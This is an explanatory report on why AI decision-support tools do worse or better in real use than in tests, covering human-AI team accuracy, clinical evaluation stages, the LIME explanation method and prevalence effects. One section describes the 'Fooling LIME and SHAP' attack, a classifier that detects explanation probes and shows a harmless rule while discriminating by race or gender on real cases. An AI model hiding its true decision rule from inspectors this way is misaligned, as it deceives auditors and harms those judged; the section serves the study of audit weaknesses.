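# Why AI tools that do well in tests often do differently when people use them

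## What changes when a person uses an AI tool instead of the tool being tested alone?

AI decision-support tools are programs that take in the facts of a case, such as an X-ray or a loan application, and return a prediction or a recommendation. Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and companies use them. In most of these places, a person such as a doctor, judge or caseworker sees the program's output and then makes the final decision. But developers usually test the program by itself, on stored cases with known answers. When people decide with the output in front of them, the results can be worse or better than expected from the test score.

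Suppose a program labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and gives the right label for 90 out of 100 stored X-rays. This is its standalone accuracy, meaning how often it is right in a test where no person decides. Suppose also that a hospital doctor, reading the same X-rays without the program, is right 80 times in 100. When the doctor uses the program, the two together may be right fewer than 90 times in 100. The doctor could match the program's accuracy by always copying its label, but would then add nothing. A doctor who sometimes rejects the program's label will sometimes be wrong to do so.

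Researchers call a person and an AI tool a human-AI team when the person makes the final decision after seeing the tool's output. Reliance is how closely that decision follows the output. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a tool and still have to rely on it. Complementarity means that the team does better than both the person alone and the tool alone. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), we should not expect this by default.

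Two changes occur between the program's 90% test result and the care patients get. First, a doctor uses the tool in a controlled study, sitting in a quiet room with stored X-rays and no patient waiting. Then doctors use it in ordinary work. *TRIAGE* describes clinic work as involving time pressure, interruptions and incomplete information about the patient. Problems at each stage need different remedies. If doctors already misuse the output in the study, a better scanner will not help. If they use it well there but badly on the ward, the cause may be the patients, the equipment or the workload.

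People also don't always perform worse in ordinary work than in a controlled study. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms in a laboratory session, including ones they had earlier read in the clinic. On average they did better in the clinic (P = .035), and they differed less from one another there. The study did not test AI advice, so it is evidence only about the move from controlled study to ordinary work, but it is a reason not to treat laboratory performance as an upper limit.

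### The accuracy of a team

A small amount of algebra makes the first change easier to follow. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy. Let *r* be the chance that the final decision is right when the tool is right, and *s* the chance that the final decision is right when the tool is wrong. The tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and these contribute *a·r* correct decisions. It is wrong in the remaining share, 1 − *a*, and these contribute (1 − *a*)*·s*. The accuracy of the team, *T*, is the sum:

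T = a·r + (1 − a)·s

This is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any task in which each case has a right answer. To compare the team with the tool, subtract *a* from both sides:

T − a = (1 − a)·s − a·(1 − r)

The first term on the right is the share of cases in which the person corrects an error by the tool. The second is the share in which the person replaces the tool's correct answer with a wrong one. The team outperforms the tool only if the first share is larger. This is hard to achieve with a very accurate tool, because there are few errors to correct and many correct answers that the person could change.

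Suppose the doctor ends up right in 92% of the cases where the program is right (*r* = 0.92) and in 35% of the cases where it is wrong (*s* = 0.35). Then *T* = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.863. The table compares this with a case in which the program's accuracy has dropped to 75% but *r* and *s* have stayed the same.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Program 90% accurate | Program 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
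| Program right, final decision right | 828 | 690 |
| Program right, doctor spoils the answer | 72 | 60 |
| Program wrong, doctor rescues the error | 35 | 88 |
| Program wrong, final decision wrong | 65 | 162 |
| Team accuracy | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| Program alone | 90% | 75% |
| Doctor alone | 80% | 80% |

The doctor gains about six points by using the 90% program, but the program alone would still do better. To match it at the same *s*, the doctor would have to raise *r* to about 0.96. A hospital would call the tool a success if it looked only at the doctor's improvement, but would be disappointed by the same data if it asked whether the doctor adds anything to the program.

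The second column is more worrying. Accuracy can fall like this because of dataset shift, a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a model and the data it meets in use. The team now beats the program, since the doctor has more of its errors to correct, but does worse than the doctor would have done alone. Suppose the unaided doctor is right 80% of the time whether or not the program is right about the same X-ray. Good advice then raises the doctor's accuracy from 80% to 92%, a gain of 12 points, while bad advice lowers it from 80% to 35%, a loss of 45. The gains easily outweigh the losses when one case in ten gets bad advice, but not when one in four does. The break-even point is a program accuracy of about 79%, below which the doctor would do better with the program switched off. With these values of *r* and *s*, complementarity occurs only between about 79% and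 81%, where the program and the doctor are about equally accurate.

All of this treats *r* and *s* as fixed, but in practice they change too. A doctor who has just noticed the program make two obvious mistakes may start overriding it more often, which would raise *s* and lower *r*. A tired doctor may override it less often, which would have the opposite effect. New errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the old ones.

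Both quantities also depend on the person's own skill. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which two people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 possible classes with an AI's help. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is correct, so they accept its correct answers and solve the other problems themselves. Avery's expected accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%. In this report's terms, *r* is 1 for both, and their accuracy differs because *s* does. Rejecting a wrong answer is enough to be right on a yes-or-no question, but with 1,000 options the person must still find the correct class.

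For the same reason, how often people follow a tool is a poor measure of how well they use it. In an experiment reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), people decided on 12 loan applications, and the AI's recommendation was right for 8 of them. The paper calculates that someone who followed 8 of the 12 recommendations could score anywhere from 33.3%, by following all 4 wrong ones and only 4 of the right ones, to 100%, by following the 8 right ones and overriding the 4 wrong ones.

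It is hard even to tell whether a person followed the advice. If a doctor would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway, agreeing with the program doesn't show that the doctor relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about any case in which the person's first judgment and the advice coincide. Most experimenters therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and then allow a revision, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But a doctor whose screen shows the program's label from the start never makes that first, independent decision, and may behave differently from the participants in these experiments.

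When researchers split their results by whether the tool was right, the two sets can differ considerably. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, people with an AI assistant generally did better than both unassisted people and the assistant alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones.

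Results also differ between individuals. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), participants who did not over-rely on the AI mostly achieved complementarity, while those who over-relied did not. This is partly true by construction, since over-reliance means a low *s*, but it still shows that an average over all users can hide a group whom the tool helps a good deal.

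### The usual order of evidence

A hospital would want to know that *a* had dropped from 0.90 to 0.75 before any patient was affected, and to have real values for *r* and *s* instead of invented ones. These numbers come from different kinds of studies, which medicine conducts in a fairly settled sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, sets out six stages, from development on past records to surveillance after release. Many tools have not gone through every stage. Among programs on the market that read images of the eye, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, a silent run for SELENA+ and only tests on past data for OphtAI.

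The sequence starts with the held-out test. Developers set some cases aside, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the held-out cases. This gives a value for *a* and exposes a model that has merely memorised its training cases. But the held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so the test cannot expose a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the world. Suppose the sickest patients in the collection all had their X-rays taken on one portable scanner. A program could score well by recognising that scanner, and it would score equally well on the held-out cases, because the sickest patients in that group were X-rayed on it too.

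External validation tests the finished model on data from a place or time that wasn't used to build it. If the model relies on a shortcut like the scanner one, *a* will often fall in this test. But the cases are still stored ones, with the images already in order, and no user is present, so the result gives no information about *r* or *s*.

Vignette studies are the first tests that can measure these changes. In them, people make decisions about written or stored cases, with no real consequences. Some vignette studies are also uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to an AI system on the same task, usually assigning them at random. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. An uplift study measures how much better or worse people do with the AI than without it. To learn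 where the difference comes from, researchers also have to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

The vignette study's weak points are its participants and its setup. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about 7 used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Values of *r* and *s* from such groups may be a poor guide to a radiologist's. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that an experimenter may call people's decisions biased only if the participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best choice, including how the experimenter would score the answers. Taking an umbrella when rain is likely is not a bad decision just because the day stays dry. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions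 about shortcomings in people's decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their conditions. The others may well have recorded real losses of accuracy, but their results don't show that biased thinking caused them.

In silent running, an AI tool receives live cases and researchers record its predictions, but clinicians do not see them, so the tool does not affect anyone's care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes running a model this way that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage that will need surgery. On a held-out fifth of the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a blocked kidney above an unblocked one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model beside normal care on 523 kidneys. Its AUROC was 0.50,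 and at the chosen cut-off it flagged every kidney as blocked.

The failure came mainly from the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85, and after retraining on both sets the model reached 0.91 to 0.92 on a further 711 kidneys. The team had suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. No held-out test would have caught the format problem. The clinicians never saw the predictions, so the failure did not affect anyone's treatment.

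A silent run is good at finding faults of that sort, along with missing inputs and slow responses. It is not evidence of benefit, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out, because the system only runs alongside care. It gives a realistic *a* but leaves *r* and *s* unknown. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients on site, and they reported relatively little about the people who would use the tool.

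From this stage on, clinicians see the tool's output. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues argue in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that users and their surroundings are part of what is being tested, so evaluation has to go in steps. Their guideline covers the small live studies that come before a large trial. A field study is any study of a tool in ordinary work, with real cases and real consequences. A pragmatic trial is a randomised field study with the usual staff, patients and interruptions. In such a trial, *a*, *r* and *s* all take their working values at once, and randomisation allows a fair comparison with care without the tool.

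Even a good trial can measure the wrong thing. A process measure scores how the work was done, such as how long a report took or how good a note was, while an outcome measure scores what happened to the person affected, such as whether the patient recovered. Our doctor could diagnose more pneumonias correctly without any more patients recovering, if the extra cases were mild and would have cleared up anyway.

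Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for outcome evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health in 28 of those 34 trials, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in 3. The search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it will have missed trials those summaries do not mention. Even if it missed several trials for each one it found, most of the devices would still have no registered trial.

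When researchers do run trials, the results are mostly favourable. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive primary result. This is evidence to weigh against reports of failure, but a positive primary result means healthier patients only if the primary endpoint was health. Teams may also be less likely to publish a disappointing trial.

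Monitoring after release is the last stage, and the only one that can follow *a*, *r* and *s* as patients, equipment and habits change over the years. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for empirical work on clinical AI after development and found 18 qualifying studies, only some of which covered tools in live use. The evidence on live use came mainly from high-income settings and leaned towards radiology. Monitoring is also difficult because it usually lacks a comparison group and because the tool can affect the records used to check it. If the doctor follows the program and writes "pneumonia" in the file, and the hospital later uses that file as the right answer, the program will appear to have been correct even if it was wrong.

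## What did Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin show about trust in classifiers?

A held-out test cannot expose a shortcut, and a silent run takes months of live cases. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), three computer scientists at the University of Washington, proposed a quicker check that anyone able to run a model could make before its release. They argued that people should see which parts of a case led a classifier to its prediction. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "flu" and "no flu". People often know enough about the subject to notice a bad reason, even if they know nothing about machine learning.

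The paper distinguishes trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A hospital decides whether to trust the model when it buys a diagnostic program, and a doctor decides whether to trust a prediction each time the program predicts flu. The hospital may be right to buy a program that is correct 90% of the time, and the doctor may still be right to reject its prediction for a patient whose symptoms don't fit. In the paper's illustration, the doctor sees sneezing and headache listed as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. She can compare these reasons with what she knows about flu and the patient.

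Developers usually decide whether to deploy a model by its accuracy on validation data, which are cases held out from training. Ribeiro and colleagues give several reasons why this accuracy does not establish how well the model will do "in the wild". One is data leakage, in which the training data contain a clue that will be missing in use. In a case they cite, patients' ID numbers were heavily correlated with the right answer in both the training and validation data. A model that relied on the numbers would score well on both and fail on new patients. Someone reading through its predictions would probably not notice, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" would reveal the problem.

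Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. A model that recommends articles might be more accurate if it favours clickbait, but the site's owner might prefer a less accurate model that doesn't drive readers away. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) recommends measuring accuracy, but not trusting a model on that basis alone.

The paper's main example uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups that researchers often use to compare classifiers. The task is to tell whether a post comes from an atheism group or a Christianity group. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, got 94% of the posts held out from training right. But its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are from the atheism group.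 In the Data Skeptic interview *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro gave the name Keith as another example. It appears in 12% of the atheism posts, and nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group. The held-out posts came from the same groups and the same people, so these shortcuts worked on them too.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin called their method LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. "Local" means that it describes the model's behaviour on one case and very similar ones. A model with a thousand interacting parts may be impossible to summarise as a whole, but close to a single case, a few words may account for most of what it does.

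LIME first describes the case in terms a person can read. For text, it records which words are present, even if the model itself represents words as long lists of numbers. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The readable version of the original case *x* is *x′*, a string of ones and zeros showing which words or patches are present.

LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by removing words at random from a text or greying out patches of an image. In the blog post's example, "I hate this movie" yields copies such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie". LIME runs the model, *f*, on each copy *z* and records the output *f(z)*, which is usually a probability.

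Copies close to the original count for more. The weight of each copy is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, the paper uses cosine distance. In a post of 100 different words, this equals one minus the square root of the share of words kept. Suppose σ is 0.25. A copy missing one word then has a weight of almost 1, a copy missing half its words has a weight of about 0.25, and a copy missing nine-tenths of them has a weight of about 0.0006.

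Finally, LIME looks for a simple model, *g*, that imitates *f* on these weighted copies. The explanation is the *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term, the loss, measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the original case. It is the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where *z′* is the readable version of the copy *z*. The second term, Ω, measures how complicated *g* is. Without it, the best imitation might use hundreds of words, too many for anyone to read.

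Ribeiro and colleagues let *g* be a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present. They used Ω to limit each explanation to at most *K* words. Finding the best *K* words would take too long, so LIME chooses *K* words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then sets their weights by ordinary least squares.

Suppose a model gives "I hate this movie" a 90% chance of being a negative review, and gives 50% to every copy without "hate". With *K* = 1, LIME would return a weight of 0.4 for "hate" and a baseline of 0.5, which reproduces the model's outputs exactly. The fit is less exact in real cases. The blog post describes a different newsgroup classifier that gave one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME assigned weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", another word from the headers. If the explanation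 is accurate, deleting both words should reduce the probability to about 0.31, and according to Ribeiro it did.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledge two limits to this approach. First, the readable description may leave out what matters. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why. Second, the model may be too irregular for a linear imitation to match, even near the case being explained. For example, the effect of a word like "not" depends on its neighbours, so a single weight describes it poorly. LIME can measure how well *g* matches *f* on the altered copies, and the researchers suggest showing this figure to the user.

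Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether LIME finds a model's actual reasons by training classifiers on book and DVD reviews that could use at most ten features for any review, so that the right answer was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the reasons simple models use. The same check is impossible for a large neural network because nobody has a list of its true reasons.

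They also simulated users. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. The simulated user had to identify the trustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. With LIME, its F1 score, which combines the share of trustworthy predictions it accepted with the share of accepted predictions that were trustworthy, was between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100. With an older method based on gradients, it was between 81.7 and 94.3. The simulated user never got tired or overlooked a word, so these scores show how much information the explanations contained but not how well people would use it.

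### Choosing which explanations to show

One explanation reveals little about a whole model, and nobody will read thousands of them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin therefore added SP-LIME, which chooses a few cases to show. "SP" stands for "submodular pick", after the mathematical property that makes the choice manageable. The user sets a budget, *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read. SP-LIME explains every case in the collection and gives each word an importance score, the square root of the sum of its weights (ignoring their signs) across all the explanations. It then looks for *B* cases whose explanations together cover words with the highest total importance. Each word counts only once, so a second case explained by the same words adds nothing.

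Suppose there are four posts, and every word in their explanations has a weight of 1.

| Post | Words in its explanation | Total importance | Added once A is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posting, Host | 3.15 | – |
| B | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| C | Posting, Keith | 2.73 | 1 |
| D | scripture, church | 2 | 2 |

"Posting" appears in three explanations and scores √3, or about 1.73. "Host" scores √2, or about 1.41, and the other words score 1 each. SP-LIME starts with A, which ties with B for the highest total. B would add no new words, so with a budget of two SP-LIME picks D next, and the user sees both the header words and the sensible ones.

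Checking every combination would take too long for a large collection, so SP-LIME picks one case at a time, always the one that adds the most coverage. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

In this example the user never learns about Keith. SP-LIME favours reasons that appear in many cases, so it may not show a rare fault, even a serious one. The Data Skeptic interviewer raised this problem about fraud detection, where nearly all transactions are honest and the few fraudulent ones could go unseen. Ribeiro agreed that the problem was important and said he had not yet worked on such cases.

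### The newsgroup experiments

In their first test of these explanations on people, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used the atheism and Christianity posts. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many of the words that wouldn't help classify text from other sources removed. To estimate how the classifiers would do in the real world, they collected 819 web pages about each subject.

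| Accuracy on | Trained on original posts | Trained on cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| New web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the held-out score would choose the wrong classifier. The classifier that scored 94.0% on held-out data did little better than chance on the web pages. The cleaned classifier's accuracy also fell, by almost 20 points, so removing the most obvious shortcuts eliminated a little less than half of the drop. Other shortcuts may have remained, and web pages are a different kind of writing from newsgroup posts.

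The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts, with explanations of up to six words from the two classifiers side by side, and then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's selection method, which made four conditions with 100 people in each.

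With LIME explanations of selected posts, 89% of participants chose the better classifier. With greedy explanations of random posts, 68% did, and the other two combinations scored 75% and 80%. LIME did better than the greedy method whether the posts were selected or random, and selected posts did better than random ones with either kind of explanation. In groups of this size, chance can easily move a score by three to five points, so the gap between 68% and 89% is convincing but the smaller differences are less certain.

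All four groups saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone. For this reason, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a later study that tested LIME and other methods on people, included a comparison with unexplained examples. Earlier work by Groce and colleagues, which Ribeiro and colleagues cite, provides some indirect evidence that explanations mattered. Participants in that work looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still did not notice its serious problems.

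A second experiment tested whether people could repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier, producing ten new ones. Five people then cleaned each of these in the same way, and five more cleaned each of the resulting 50, producing 250 classifiers. None of the workers saw the web pages or knew that they existed, but accuracy on those pages rose, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts. A round took each person 3.6 minutes on average. The workers also largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the roughly 200 words deleted on average with SP-LIME, 174 were chosen by at least half of the users.

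This result is more useful than the first, which only showed that people could tell two classifiers apart, because it led to a better classifier. But the task was easy for people to judge, since anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with belief in God. A radiologist may find it much harder to say whether a grey patch near the edge of a lung is a legitimate reason for a diagnosis.

In both experiments, the "real world" was a second dataset. Medical researchers would call the test on the web pages external validation. People judged the classifiers, but nobody used one to make a decision of their own.

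### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known experiment in their paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used a classifier they had deliberately made bad. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. In an interview, Ribeiro said they were imitating a story that machine learning lecturers often tell, about a military program that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect the time of day when the photographs were taken. He did not know whether the story was true.

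Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same images with LIME's explanations, which greyed out everything except the patches that had most influenced the prediction, and asked again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

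| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow also suggested other patterns, and Ribeiro recalled people pointing to the wolf's eyes or the husky's nose. Afterwards, nearly all the students identified the snow, and they were much more certain. The increase from 12 students to 25 is large for such a small group, and it is strong evidence that the explanations helped people find this flaw.

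But the researchers had planted the flaw, and it was very easy to spot once an explanation showed a patch of snow. The students also answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Some students might have worked out the pattern with another look, or guessed from being asked again that something was wrong.

The fall in trust, from 10 students to 3, is harder to interpret. All 27 judged a bad classifier, so a student who became suspicious of every classifier after seeing any explanation would have given the right answer. To show that explanations help people trust the right classifiers, an experiment also has to include a good classifier and check that people still trust it. The newsgroup choice comes closer to showing this, because general suspicion would not help someone pick the better of two classifiers. But a participant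 could correctly prefer the 69% classifier without knowing whether 69% was good enough for any purpose.

Explanations can also increase trust. When Google's Inception, a neural network for recognising images, labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME showed that the label came from a part that looks the same on both instruments. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that he still trusted the network because the mistake was sensible. Trusting the model for that reason may be reasonable, but a user who accepted the wrong label because the explanation looked plausible would be over-relying on the tool. None of the experiments with people measured how often this happens.

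They also did not measure reliance. The students said whether they trusted a classifier, and the online workers chose between two classifiers or edited one. No doctor used LIME to diagnose a patient, so the flu example is an illustration. In the formula for team accuracy, deleting bad words can raise *a*, the accuracy of the tool, but the paper has no data on *r* or *s*, the user's success when the tool is right and when it is wrong. Other researchers have directly tested whether explanations improve *r* and *s*.

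### How reliable are LIME's own explanations?

All of this assumes that LIME reports a model's reasons correctly. The most common objection, according to *Green LIME* (2025), is that it can give different explanations of the same prediction. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so a second run uses different copies and may produce different weights, or even different words. *S-LIME* (2021) tested this on breast cancer data with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. It ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case and found that the top five features varied between runs. It attributes this to the random copies and to Lasso, which can select features that matter only by coincidence. *SAM* (2020) found the same problem with images, where the highlighted areas often changed with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

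Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", because it gives little weight to distant copies. The disagreement is partly about how many copies to make. Ribeiro's team used 15,000 for each explanation in their simulated experiments. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested LIME on text and found that explanations became more stable as the number of copies grew. On a set of film reviews, though, small changes in the number made a large difference below about 4,000 copies. According to the study, existing analyses had used as few as 500.

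*BayLIME* (2020) observes that LIME spends most of its time running the model on the copies, so the best way to speed it up is to make fewer copies, but this makes the explanations less consistent. In 2016, explaining one prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats another setting, the definition of closeness, as a further source of uncertainty, and users have no obvious way to know which value is right.

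A user can fix LIME's random seed and get the same explanation every time, but this only hides the variation. It is more honest to run LIME repeatedly and report how well the results agree. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes measures of this agreement. *S-LIME* and *BayLIME* offer modified versions of the method meant to vary less.

Instability probably had little effect on the 2016 experiments, because a cue as strong as the snow would turn up in most runs and SP-LIME draws on explanations of many cases. Instability matters more when someone needs the exact reasons for a single decision, such as a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

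A developer who wants to deceive poses a more serious problem. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a classifier that discriminates in every real decision but looks harmless when LIME is used to explain it. Sameer Singh, who helped create LIME, co-wrote the paper. SHAP is a related method that also alters the input and measures how the output changes, with weights derived from game theory.

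The attack exploits the fact that altered copies don't look like real cases. For data in tables, Slack and colleagues produced LIME-style copies by adding random noise to every value. Plotted beside real records, these copies were clearly different, so it was easy to train a detector to tell them apart. The deceptive classifier, *e*, then has two rules:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

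Here *f* is the biased rule and ψ is a harmless one. The classifier applies *f* to real applicants or defendants and ψ to altered copies of their data. LIME bases its explanation mostly on the altered copies, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

They tried this on three datasets. The first, COMPAS, contains the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, with scores from a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The researchers wrote their own rule, which labelled defendants high-risk purely by race, and then disguised it. They did not test the commercial program. The second dataset describes 1,994 US communities and their crime rates. The third describes 1,000 German loan applicants, for whom the biased rule used gender. The table shows how often the disguise moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation when the harmless rule used a single feature. It also shows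 how often the disguised classifier made the same decision as the openly biased one on held-out cases.

| Dataset | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

In LIME's explanation for one defendant, the attack changed the weight of race from −0.42 to 0 and the weight of a meaningless feature from 0 to 0.42. The attack worked equally well across a wide range of values for σ and with a different measure of distance, so an inspector could not defeat it by adjusting LIME's settings. But when the attack's detector could not tell altered copies from real records, both LIME and SHAP identified race as the most important feature.

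This is strong evidence against using LIME to inspect a company's model from outside when the company has something to hide. It is much weaker evidence against developers using LIME to examine their own work, as in the newsgroup experiments, because they have no reason to disguise anything. Still, a model that nobody has disguised can have a milder form of the same weakness. LIME's explanation depends on how the model handles sentences with half their words missing, and a model that behaves sensibly on real sentences may behave oddly on those.

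Ribeiro had given a good reason for using such copies. In the interview, he pointed out that a sample of real posts would contain the same regularities as the training data. If "Posting" and "Host" always appear together in real posts, only a copy with just one of them can show which the model uses. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), added another kind of explanation, called Anchors, which gives conditions sufficient for a prediction instead of a list of weights. *SHLIME* (2025) is a direct reply to Slack and colleagues and is meant to defeat their attack. If a defence relies on making copies realistic enough to escape the detector, those copies may also keep the regularities that LIME was designed to break up.

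## Why does a model's measured accuracy fall after release?

The newsgroup classifier did far worse on web pages than on held-out posts, although nobody was using it to make decisions. A medical tool can lose accuracy in the same way between its developer's test and its first months in a hospital. The causes can lie in the model, in the records it learned from or in the way people score it, so its measured accuracy can fall before any doctor has followed or rejected its output.

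### Rare illnesses and false alarms

A tool's alarms can become much less reliable even when the tool works exactly as well as before. A yes-or-no test is usually described by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. Suppose both are 90%. If a developer tries the test on 1,000 people, half of them ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If a clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 2% are ill, it flags 18 ill people and 98 healthy ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

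| Per 1,000 people | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, alarm | 450 | 18 |
| Ill, no alarm | 50 | 2 |
| Healthy, alarm | 50 | 98 |
| Healthy, no alarm | 450 | 882 |
| Share of all answers that are right | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 15.5% |

In the clinic there are 49 healthy people for every ill one, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces far more alarms than the illness does. The share of alarms that are right is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. If *p* is the share of people who are ill,

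PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With *p* = 0.02, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.155.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images were labelled as pneumonia. They then tested it on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. In each place they set the alarm threshold to catch about 95% of the cases. At Mount Sinai 48% of the alarms were right, but at the NIH only 1.4% were. The network was also worse at recognising X-rays without pneumonia at the NIH, where its specificity was 17.5%, compared with 43.2% at Mount Sinai. But even with the Mount Sinai specificity, the formula shows that only about 2% of the alarms at the NIH would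 have been right, so the rarity of pneumonia there explains nearly all of the drop.

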